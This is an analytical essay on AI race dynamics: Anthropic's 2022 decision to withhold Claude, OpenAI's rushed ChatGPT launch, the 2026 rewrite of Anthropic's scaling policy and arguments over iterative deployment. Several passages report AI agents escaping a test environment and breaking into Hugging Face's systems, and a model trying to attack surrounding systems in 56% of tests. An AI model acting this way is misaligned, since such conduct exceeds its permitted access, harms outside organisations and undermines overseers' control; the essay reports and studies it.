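Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI before it launched ChatGPT. Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) also gives the rumour as a reason for OpenAI's hurry. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, the article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, though we don't know how many of them had heard the rumour themselves.

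The most specific account is Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), which Inside Retail carried in full. Four people familiar with the matter said that as soon as OpenAI heard about Anthropic's product, Altman ordered staff to fast-track a competing one. Some OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was separately building a chat interface. At one point, officials had considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023.

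All of these accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the same people may have talked to more than one reporter, so we can't add together the number of sources in each account. Neither Roose nor Reuters cites a document from November 2022. The Reuters sources were recalling events from more than three years earlier, when both companies were preparing to go public and people close to them had reasons to shape the story. Still, Roose's column came out within ten weeks of the launch, and it already mentions the two-week deadline and the fear of being beaten.

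I put the most weight on the claim that competition made OpenAI hurry, and somewhat less on the claim that the competitor was Anthropic. The March 2023 date is the least certain part. "Considered at one point" describes something much less definite than a fixed plan, though the date fits Roose's report that OpenAI intended to release chatbots alongside GPT-4 early that year.

None of the reporters explains how OpenAI heard about Claude. Its staff may have heard from friends who had used Claude on Slack. The two companies' staff had many friends in common because Anthropic's founders had all come from OpenAI.

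OpenAI may already have been thinking about releasing models ahead of competitors before it heard the rumour. On 1 October 2022, about six weeks earlier, Altman emailed the board about a different project, a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could download and run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does", and predicted that this would discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026).

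Altman was therefore already prepared to use a release to get ahead of competitors and hold them back. A rumour about another company's chatbot might have had the same effect a few weeks later. Altman also argued in the email that a release can slow a race by making it less attractive to enter. ChatGPT had the opposite effect on investors, but a free model of modest ability might conceivably have worked as he hoped.

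### Would an assurance to rivals have helped?

One possible lesson is that holding back doesn't work. Anthropic chose not to release a finished chatbot, and a rival rushed out its own anyway.

A narrower lesson, that rivals can't respond to restraint they don't know about, fits the facts at least as well. OpenAI's leaders seem to have known that Anthropic had a chatbot but not that it meant to keep it off the market, so they couldn't tell whether it was holding back or about to launch. Amodei compared his decision to a prisoner's dilemma, but if OpenAI thought Anthropic was about to launch, it didn't know there was any cooperation to return. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can have the same problem when their progress stays hidden for too long.

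Anthropic could have tried to reassure OpenAI in several ways, but each had drawbacks. A private message would have been easy to send whether or not it was true, so OpenAI had little reason to believe it. Relations were also poor. A person who spoke to Amodei in 2020 told Perrigo that Amodei had distrusted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, before leaving the company. A public promise not to release Claude before a certain date would have been more credible, because breaking it would have made Anthropic look bad, but it would also have revealed that Claude existed. An agreement between the two competitors on when to launch their products might have drawn scrutiny from antitrust regulators.

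Even a fully believable promise might have failed. Roose's sources spoke of rival companies in the plural, so OpenAI's leaders may have feared Google or others as well. OpenAI's leaders also wanted feedback from users, which required a release. Amodei said in 2026 that a couple of other companies could see how powerful these models were. For his restraint to work, all of them had to hold back, and he could make that commitment only for Anthropic.

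We can't tell from a single case which lesson is right. To show that restraint fails even when rivals know about it, we would want a case where a developer announced it was holding back and its rivals believed it but hurried anyway. No developer made such an announcement in 2022.

### What the delay bought and what it cost

Whether the world "gained a few months" depends on what we compare the delay with. We based the dates below on Perrigo's account of when training ended, allowed a month to prepare a launch, and assumed that people would have adopted Claude as they adopted ChatGPT.

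| What happens in 2022 | First hugely popular chatbot |
|---|---|
| Anthropic launches Claude soon after training it | about the end of September 2022 |
| Anthropic holds Claude back and OpenAI hears about it (the actual course of events) | 30 November 2022 |
| Anthropic holds Claude back and OpenAI never hears about it | perhaps March 2023 |

Holding Claude back delayed the AI boom by about two months compared with releasing it immediately. The delay could have been as long as six months if the spring version was already good enough to release. Even though hardly anyone could use the chatbot, the boom still came about three and a half months earlier than it would have if OpenAI had never heard about Claude.

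So Amodei is right that withholding Claude sped up the race less than releasing it would have. But some of his critics told Perrigo that Anthropic increases competitive pressure simply by building frontier models, whatever it does with them afterwards, and on the Reuters account, building Claude did increase that pressure. Anthropic argues in *Core views* that researchers need the most capable models to study their dangers, because some problems appear only in large models and some safety methods work only on them. If that is true, the research can't be done without adding some pressure. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that it has to keep its safety work from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology.

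The delay probably had a much smaller effect on capability. If investment explains half of the extra progress since 2024, postponing that investment by two months holds back the best models by about two weeks. Meanwhile, the public lost two months it could have spent getting used to chatbots. Considering only these two effects, the delay slightly reduced the time society had to prepare.

But the sum leaves out care over safety, which was Amodei's main worry. Google loosened its reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and a Claude launch in September might have led it to do so two months sooner. If so, the value of holding Claude back depends on whether anyone made good use of those two months. Only Anthropic's staff and a few outsiders knew there was anything to prepare for, so the benefit had to come from Anthropic's own safety testing and research. The company did use Claude for research,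 and it could point to work such as Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model partly on AI feedback based on written principles, so that it needs less human feedback. It hasn't explained which results it would have missed or reached later if it had also been running a popular chatbot, though that would certainly have distracted a company of 50 people.

The delay cost Anthropic a lot of business, but the company recovered. According to Reuters, Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, until an update to its programming tool, Claude Code, put it in a strong position with business customers in late 2025. By June 2026 it had filed for a stock-market listing, a week before OpenAI did. The delay may have pushed Anthropic towards business customers, who turned out to be lucrative, though it had other reasons to focus on them.

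Amodei has called Anthropic's advantage in 2022 a "one-time overhang". An overhang is unused capability that somebody could suddenly put to use. The phrase is fair, because the opportunity to hold back a chatbot lasted only until a rival released one. After ChatGPT came out, keeping Claude private would have lost Anthropic customers without delaying anything.

### Had Anthropic promised not to push the frontier?

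In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public. This surprised several people who had followed the company. They had understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only models slightly behind its competitors' best.

Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, reportedly believed that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. The writer known as Gwern recalled discussing this with Amodei in late October 2022, when Anthropic had Claude but ChatGPT was not yet out. Gwern came away thinking that Anthropic would invest heavily in large models, release only its second-best model, and wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up. This would have let the company stay relevant without adding to the race. Gwern thought the first two generations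 of Claude matched this policy.

Anthropic employees who replied to the criticism denied that the company had ever made such a commitment. Some described it instead as a rough strategic priority at the time. One, who had been close to the AI safety community since before Anthropic existed, had barely heard of the supposed promise until Claude 3 came out. He recalled that people at the company had talked about considering carefully when to release models, and had always made clear that these were general thoughts about strategy.

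The published record supports the employees on the narrow question, since *Core views* contains no promise to stay behind. It even suggests the opposite, because Anthropic wrote that the gap between Claude and the best public models had become smaller, which may still have left Claude ahead. But it did tell readers that the company didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities and had held back a model ahead of the field. A reader could reasonably expect Anthropic to keep behaving that way.

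Amodei's private statements are harder to judge. Two people came away with nearly the same impression, which makes a misunderstanding less likely, though both were recalling conversations from some time before. He may have described his intentions honestly and changed them later, or he may have been vague in a way that let investors and safety researchers hear what they wanted to. Critics say the difference matters little to anyone who invested in Anthropic, took a job there or trusted it because of what he said. They add that people should therefore be more careful about the company's other assurances.

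Money was probably a major reason for the change. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, that frontier models that year would cost about $1 billion, and that the next generation might cost ten times as much. Investors seem unlikely to pay those sums to a company that had promised never to sell the best product.

Anthropic's defenders pointed out that, apart from a test of difficult science questions, Claude 3 was only slightly better than the original GPT-4 and did worse than a version OpenAI had released in November 2023. The Epoch index also shows only a small advance. So even if Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier, it broke that promise only marginally with Claude 3.

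Anthropic's later releases have spurred its rivals, which is roughly what it had tried to avoid in 2022. After the Claude Code update in late 2025, OpenAI moved more resources into Codex, its competing product. OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic. Amodei redirected researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Reuters that whenever Anthropic releases something, the bet is that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa.

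### The 2026 rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy

By the time of Claude 3, Anthropic had replaced informal restraint with a written policy. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, it pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures. Amodei hoped that competitors would copy the policy and that governments would eventually make something like it binding. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. In the terms of *Decoding Intentions*, Anthropic was now tying its hands, because it had made a public commitment and would lose credibility if it broke it.

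Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies AI and society, told Perrigo in 2024 that such a process "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". He said governments had to stop companies from setting their own thresholds.

In late February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the company had narrowed its conditions for delaying a model that could pose catastrophic risks. It would still delay development and release as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

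There is a sensible argument for this condition. A developer with a long lead can pause for some months and stay ahead, so its pause delays the arrival of the dangerous capability. A developer level with its rivals delays it very little by pausing, and may let a less careful company take the lead. Anthropic had made a related argument in *Core views*, warning that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on models far behind the frontier.

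The condition removes the commitment when it is most needed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers cut the most corners when they are nearly level. If every developer adopted Anthropic's rule and several were close together, none would believe it had a significant lead and none would pause, even if all of them thought their models dangerous. The rule also depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead. Neither outsiders nor, for the most part, Anthropic can check that belief without knowing what its rivals have built but not yet released. OpenAI's reaction to the rumour about Claude is an example of how a developer behaves when it has to guess.

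The rewritten policy is a retreat from the 2023 version, which tied a pause to how dangerous a model was and not to where competitors stood. It is less of a change from what Anthropic did in 2022, when the company also held its model back while it thought it was ahead and released it once others had caught up.

The rewrite also doesn't show that Anthropic had stopped accepting losses on principle. Around the same time, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department cut its use of Claude in response. Then in April, Anthropic gave only about forty companies access to its Mythos model instead of releasing it to the general public.

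## The argument that releases give society time to adapt

OpenAI thinks releases can give the world more time, whereas Anthropic held back its first chatbot because it feared that a release would leave too little time to make AI safe. OpenAI set out its reasons in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), three months after launching ChatGPT. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Its policy for reaching AGI is *iterative deployment*, which means releasing successively stronger models so that OpenAI and society can learn from each one.

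### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn about AI from systems they can use. Most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, according to OpenAI, so it is hard to plan without experience.
2. Society can absorb several small steps more easily than one large one. A gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adjust the economy and pass regulations.
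3. Mistakes cost less while models are weak. OpenAI wants to avoid situations where developers get only one chance to make a powerful system safe.
4. Therefore, early releases leave society better prepared for powerful AI.

The first three premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because early releases might also bring powerful AI closer. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might one day outweigh the benefits of deployment, and said it would change its plans significantly if that happened.

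It didn't say how anyone would know when that point had come. Altman had shown a draft to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares commented that this passage was too vague for him to quite understand. The published version makes clear that the plans are those for continuous deployment, but it still gives no threshold.

### What people can learn only from a release

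*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* lists several kinds of information that help society prepare. Some, such as reports of how much computing power developers are using, is available before a model exists. Tests for dangerous capabilities can provide more before the model's release. A forecast can be enough to start defensive work. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected the spread of AI that finds software flaws.

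Researchers also need information that comes only from use, such as where people are relying on AI and what has gone wrong. The paper points out that AI often causes harm much less directly and predictably than smoking causes disease, so laboratory tests are a poor substitute for experience. Developers can collect only some of this information during a limited release.

The premise is weaker for technical safety research. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. That is a reason to build such models and let researchers study them, but the research doesn't require releasing them to the public.

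Soares doubted that alignment researchers, who try to get AI to do what people want, needed stronger models. He thought that if AI capabilities stopped advancing, these researchers would still have many years of work to do, such as learning how existing models work internally.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander reported that alignment researchers he had talked to already had as much work as they could handle. One told him that the case for faster progress had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

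Altman still defended the premise in November 2026. By then OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations. Altman described these incidents as lessons and said facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of his remarks. He called the Hugging Face incident the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, in an interview summarised in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

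But those agents ran on an unreleased model and had escaped from a test environment, so OpenAI learned from its model's contact with the real world without releasing it to the public. A defender of releases could reply that mainly the company involved learns from an internal accident, unless it tells everyone else. This is a good reason to disclose accidents, but it gives less support to releasing models.

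### Small steps at a faster pace

Alexander accepted that society would cope better with gradual change, but he didn't think OpenAI was providing it. He argued that a developer that wanted society to adjust would release one model, wait until society had adapted to it and researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. Instead, GPT-4 was about to follow ChatGPT and the Bing chatbot within months, and he said nobody thought society had even partly adapted to those two. He considered OpenAI gradual only in that it wasn't doing years of secret research and then releasing everything at once.

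More frequent releases make each step smaller, but they don't reduce the total change. Suppose capability rises by 8 points a year on some scale when developers release a model once a year, and by 12 points when they release one every quarter because competition is stronger. Each quarterly step is only 3 points, but society has to absorb 50% more change every year.

A release could use up the time it is meant to provide, mainly by speeding up AI development. Alexander wrote that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" because the money and research behind them bring dangerous AI closer. He cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) had moved from about 2043 to 2031, so alignment researchers who had thought they had twenty years now seemed to have eight.

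He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. The change also can't be attributed entirely to OpenAI's work, because some of it may reflect forecasters learning that AI had all along been closer than they thought. In that case, OpenAI's releases gave people a more accurate idea of how much time they had, which is one of the claimed benefits of releases.

Alexander hadn't asked OpenAI for its full reasoning, so he reconstructed arguments a defender might make. In one, careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones and can use up that lead by slowing down. Researchers would learn more from two extra years with nearly dangerous models than with weak ones, so the careful developers should keep going now and slow down later.

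Another argument is that at some point an AI will do something frightening but limited, after which governments and companies will finally cooperate. It would be better for this to happen five years before truly dangerous AI arrives than five months before, and moving fast now might lengthen that interval.

In both arguments, developers give up time now to gain some later. If they give up four years to gain one, the later year has to be worth more than the four earlier ones. Alexander doubted that developers would get the later year at all. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months, so nobody had built up a large lead to use later. The plan also depends on companies giving up profitable products just when they become most valuable. And it depends on governments responding sensibly to a frightening accident, though people had laughed off the Bing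 chatbot's threats to its users.

A defender can fairly answer that no company can adopt Alexander's alternative alone, as Anthropic found when it held back Claude. But that is a reason for developers to slow down together, and it doesn't show that OpenAI's actual pace helped anyone prepare.

Soares expected some sharp changes in AI that have little to do with how often developers release models, and he didn't think continuous deployment would smooth them out. OpenAI partly agreed, since it expected the transition to happen quickly in its final stages even if it began slowly. A system that speeds up AI research could improve its successors inside a company faster than the company releases them, so the public would still face a large jump in capability.

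### The overhang argument

While a developer holds a model back, hardware gets cheaper, researchers find better methods, and the developer may keep training stronger models in private. According to the overhang argument, this unused potential builds up until someone uses it, causing a larger jump in capability than the steps gradual releases would have brought.

If every developer kept its models private for three years and then released its best one, the public would get three years of progress in a day. The new model would also spread quickly because it would be cheap to run. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that the cost of a given level of intelligence had been falling about 40-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $400 when a model is new costs $10 a year later and 25 cents a year after that. With an early release, the few people who can afford the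 model get it first, instead of everybody getting it at once.

A second version of the argument is about hardware. Alexander presents it using IQ as a loose measure of AI capability. People might be able to cope with an AI of IQ 200, and even use it for alignment research, but not with one of IQ 1000, so they should want a long interval between the two.

If researchers work hard now, they will find most of the easy improvements in method, and further progress will depend on building bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. A developer that has just spent $100 million on computers will need a while to raise $1 billion, and other people will probably notice an order that large. If researchers hold back, an AI system with an IQ of 200 might find the easy improvements itself and reach an IQ of 1000 on computers that already exist.

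This version of the argument supports doing research early, which a developer could do without releasing anything. It supports release only if the research depends on customers' money or on what users discover.

But customers' money also weakens the argument, because a popular release attracts investors, who pay for more hardware. Suppose the computing power available to AI developers doubles every year when there are no popular products and triples when there are. After three years, developers have 8 times as much in the first case and 27 times as much in the second. Developers who held back releases until then could make a sudden eightfold jump. Releasing models throughout avoids that jump and gives society more practice, but society also needs more practice, because it faces models trained with more than three times as much computing power at the same date.

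How much this reply matters depends on how much of the spending releases cause. The reply became harder to dismiss in 2025, when the big cloud companies' spending rose above its earlier trend. Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that OpenAI was buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue was relatively small, and he gave universal prosperity as the reason. A company worried mainly about spare hardware would have reason not to build so far ahead of demand.

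Defenders of the overhang argument can still say that hardware would have improved anyway, since companies also buy chips for other purposes, and that large data centres are at least visible to governments. The argument is therefore strongest against pausing releases while research and chip-building continue, and weak against slowing all three.

### Whether lessons from weak models carry over

The third premise requires that mistakes with weak models teach people something about strong ones. Alexander doubted that they would teach enough. A researcher studying industrial robot arms in the 1970s wouldn't have learned anything useful about today's AI. Researchers can now study how to stop a chatbot from saying offensive things, but not how to stop an AI from inventing superweapons, because no AI can do that yet. Alexander used this point to explain the case for saving time until later, but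 it also counts against the value of early releases.

Soares was more pessimistic, because he thought developers would face some problems they had only one chance to solve, and that deploying weak systems wouldn't help them avoid those. The argument for deployment also looked to him like a rationalisation for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. One reason to take the first worry seriously is that a weak model that tries to deceive its developers will probably fail, so they can correct it and try again, but a method that works on that model may only teach a stronger one to deceive them more successfully.

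OpenAI has moved some way towards this view. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), it conceded that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Some evidence suggests that lessons from one model carry over to the next. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks to test whether they would attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of simulated tests, while Astra, the stronger model that followed, never did. But OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and a model that passes a test based on the last accident can still cause a different one. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

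The premise is more convincing for misuse by people than for AI that acts against people's wishes. A bank that learns to check callers' voices because criminals can fake them will still need those checks when the fakes improve. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, draws this distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools, but none of controlling machines more capable than themselves. She is much less hopeful that adaptation will work for AI that acts against people's wishes.

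### How OpenAI has changed the argument

The 2025 post attributed the disagreement over ChatGPT to different expectations about how AI will develop. People who expected sudden progress had seen the release as harmful, while those who expected continuous progress had seen it as a chance to learn. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive in a single sudden moment, which developers could only practise for by treating weak models with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It now expected AGI to be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the best way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

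The disagreement is also about speed. Someone can expect smooth progress and still object to a release because it makes that progress too fast.

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. He considers GPT-2's staged release to have been iterative deployment already, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. The article also notes that OpenAI's new view suits its commercial strategy. If Brundage is right, iterative deployment can include months of deliberate delay, and people can support it without supporting everything OpenAI has released under that name.

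OpenAI's later statements put more weight on slowing down. In November 2025, it called the gap between what AI could do and how most people used it "immense". ChatGPT had launched almost three years earlier, so frequent releases had not been enough to keep most people up to date. OpenAI also acknowledged that society might not be able to adapt to superintelligence in the normal way, and that the whole field might need to slow down to study systems close to improving themselves.

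Altman wrote in April 2026 that society has to understand and integrate each new level of capability, and that this "requires time". He added that iterative deployment wasn't OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that the company might sometimes have to give people less freedom to use AI in return for more resilience. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when society's defences were falling behind. OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that developers might need to slow down together at critical moments, but had treated this as a long-term question.

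OpenAI still supports broad access. In October 2026 Altman told Politico that the world should accept some bad consequences in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it, according to a Hungarian report of the interview, Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026). He rejected the idea that a single laboratory in San Francisco should hold the technology and hand out its benefits. This is partly an argument about power, so it could justify a release even if the release left society with less time to prepare.

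A month later, Altman said it would be "very bad" if the world and AI companies treated the next four years like the last four (quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). He may have meant that the stakes had risen, not that OpenAI had been wrong before. On 30 November, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, which could rise as safety measures improved (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

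An OpenAI essay published the same day proposed requiring developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. This resembles the stop-and-wait version of gradualism that Alexander asked for in 2023. But Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. A developer could meet that condition long before schools, courts or hospitals had adapted to the previous model.

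### The adaptation buffer

Toner judges the time available for adaptation by how quickly AI capabilities spread after they first appear. Training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but matching any given level of performance rapidly gets cheaper. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Restricting access to a dangerous capability therefore becomes harder and more intrusive over time, because more people have the means to get it.

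She calls the time it takes for frontier capabilities to reach widely available models an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can build defences. For cyberattacks, that could mean helping power and water companies rework their security. For biological weapons, it could mean stockpiling protective equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

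Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay a capability's wide availability, for instance by keeping a new frontier model private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent. Or researchers can forecast dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders start preparing sooner.

The buffer can start without a public release. Toner thought it had already begun for AI that helps novices make known biological weapons, citing a document in which OpenAI reported its own test results. A public release can alert defenders who would have ignored such a document, but it can also give criminals the capability sooner. If a release makes the capability widely available three months sooner, it has to alert defenders more than three months earlier to give them more time to prepare.

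Toner doesn't claim that the buffer will be long enough. Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, or society might face several new threats at once.

*Societal Adaptation* gives further reasons why extra time may not protect society. A launch can make people aware of a risk much sooner, but choosing and carrying out an effective response requires institutions with enough money and expertise, and often cooperation between countries. After the dangers of smoking were widely understood, it still took decades to introduce measures against it. The paper still recommends staged release because it gives society more time to respond.

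### A break-even example

A simple calculation shows how much acceleration a release can cause before it stops being worthwhile. The numbers are an illustration, not estimates.

Suppose a developer can release a model now or hold it back for *h* years. Society prepares at a rate *r*₀ before the public sees the model and at a faster rate *r*₁ afterwards. If the developer waits, a dangerous capability arrives *T* years from now, where *T* is longer than *h*. If it releases the model now, the capability arrives *a* years sooner. The total preparation by the time the capability arrives is:

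- *r*₁(*T* − *a*) if the developer releases now
- *r*₀*h* + *r*₁(*T* − *h*) if it waits

Releasing now leaves society better prepared if the first total is larger, that is, if *a* < *h*(1 − *r*₀/*r*₁). With *h* = 1 year and *r*₀/*r*₁ = 0.25, the break-even value of *a* is 0.75 years, or nine months.

For example, suppose *r*₁ is one unit a year and *T* is five years. Waiting gives 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 units of preparation. Releasing now gives 4.5 units if the release brings the danger forward by six months, but only 4 if it does so by a year.

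The earlier comparison of *d* and *a* is the special case in which society does nothing to prepare before a release (*r*₀ = 0). The more people can prepare using forecasts, test results and announcements, the less acceleration a release can justify. If they can prepare at half speed without the model, the break-even acceleration falls from nine months to six.

The break-even also falls if the public would soon have got a similar system anyway. Without ChatGPT, the public would probably have got a similar chatbot within two to six months, which gives a break-even of 1.5 to 4.5 months at the original ratio. The launch is estimated to have brought later capabilities forward by zero to three months. These ranges overlap, so the launch could have helped or hurt.

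Preparation may also be slow to start. Suppose it stays at *r*₀ for 18 months after any release, while committees meet and budgets are approved. If the danger is five years away, the break-even is still nine months, because the slow start reduces total preparation by the same amount whether the release comes now or next year.

If the danger is only two years away, though, the break-even drops to four and a half months, because a release now leaves at most six months of faster preparation and any acceleration shortens that period. If the danger is less than 18 months away, preparation doesn't speed up in time, so any acceleration makes things worse.

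The result changes most if the faster preparation ends early. Suppose people prepare at rate *r*₁ for two years after a release, then lose interest and return to *r*₀. If the danger is five years away, they spend two years at *r*₁ whether the developer releases now or waits, so releasing early brings no benefit to offset any acceleration it causes.

Lessons that don't carry over to later models have a similar but smaller effect. If half of what people do in the first year turns out to be useless against those models, the break-even point falls by half.

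| Assumption (*h* = 1 year, *r*₀/*r*₁ = 0.25) | Danger arrives in | Break-even acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation speeds up at once and continues | 5 years | 9 months |
| It speeds up 18 months after release | 5 years | 9 months |
| It speeds up 18 months after release | 2 years | 4.5 months |
| It speeds up at once but slows again after 2 years | 5 years | none |
| Half of the first year's work is useless later | 5 years | 4.5 months |

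Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that when interest fades, the next release revives it. A new model every year or so could keep people preparing at the faster rate and restore the nine-month break-even for the first release. But each later release may also speed up rivals, so a developer that relies on these releases to hold society's attention has to count the acceleration from all of them.

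## What the public, governments and researchers did after releases

ChatGPT's launch sped up preparation, and the public concern that followed has lasted almost four years. But governments and schools later reversed several of the decisions they made in that period, and few of the surviving measures have a track record of success.

### What people noticed

The Pew Research Center (2026), a US polling organisation, has asked Americans six times how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

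| Survey | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew carried out the December 2022 survey about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so it mostly measures opinion from before the chatbot spread. Concern had risen by one point in the previous 13 months, and it rose by 14 points in the next eight. (Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, but that can't explain a jump after 2022.) The release of the image generator Stable Diffusion and worldwide coverage of Lemoine's claim that Google's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient both came during those 13 months, but neither had much effect on the figures.

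Most of the people who became worried in 2023 had not used ChatGPT. Only 18% of adults had ever used it that year, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Among people aged 65 and over, 4% had used it and 61% were more concerned than excited about AI. They must have learned about it from the news or from other people, which suggests that people can become aware of AI without using it. But the news they heard was largely about a product that millions of others were using.

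Younger people's concern rose later. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that the share of under-30s who were mainly concerned rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Over the same period, their use of ChatGPT rose from 43% to 61%. Their concern may come from what they learned by using it, or from fear for their jobs, since 73% now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

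In early 2026, 56% of American adults still said they didn't use ChatGPT, including 81% of those 65 and over, so many people have little of the first-hand experience that OpenAI thinks society needs. The Next Web (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans in the same survey thought AI was advancing too quickly.

Polls differ on how much AI mattered in the US elections of November 2026. *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (International Business Times, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Republican pollster who found that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote. Both results could be right, because a voter can call AI a major factor and still care more about something else.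 Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

Voters were reacting at least partly to the data centres themselves. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes worries about the environment and local resources, although people who thought AI would do more harm than good were also more likely to oppose data centres. This opposition could slow the race, but it doesn't protect anyone from a dangerous model that already exists. Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect temporary bans on new data centres, which could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US capacity. If these bans happen, the public's reaction will offset some of the acceleration that earlier releases caused.

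### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI. The law would impose strict duties on software for screening job applicants, for example, but not on spam filters. General-purpose models didn't fit this scheme because customers can build them into thousands of different products. The campaign group Future of Life Institute and others pointed out this gap that August, according to *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk works for the group and helped to shape the rules that followed, so he has an interest in how people see them.

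EU governments had been working on rules for general-purpose AI for about a year when ChatGPT launched. Six days later, they adopted a common position that covered general-purpose AI, according to a Council of the EU press release (2022). But the position left the Commission to decide later how the duties would apply.

Lawmakers went much further after ChatGPT's launch. POLITICO's *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* reported that two German members of the European Parliament gave speeches drafted by ChatGPT to highlight the need to control AI. In June 2023 the Parliament proposed separate duties for large models. The final agreement that December required developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models also had to test them, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

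Specialists found the gap while OpenAI was still offering GPT-3 only to approved customers, but politicians seem to have needed a mass-market release before they would agree to binding duties.

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the Commission's drafting of the original law, agrees with Uuk that ChatGPT's launch changed the law, but he thinks the haste made it worse. He told a Swiss newspaper that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged apocalyptic predictions. As Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* summarises it, lawmakers attached a new section to a nearly finished law instead of starting a separate, careful process.

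Competition then nearly weakened the new rules. Fortune (2023) reported that in November 2023, Germany, France and Italy turned against binding duties for these models and proposed that companies regulate themselves. Germany and France each had a start-up that hoped to compete with OpenAI. The French one, Mistral, was seven months old and had raised its first money during the boom that followed ChatGPT's launch. That launch had made the rules politically possible, but it had also helped create companies that lobbied against them.

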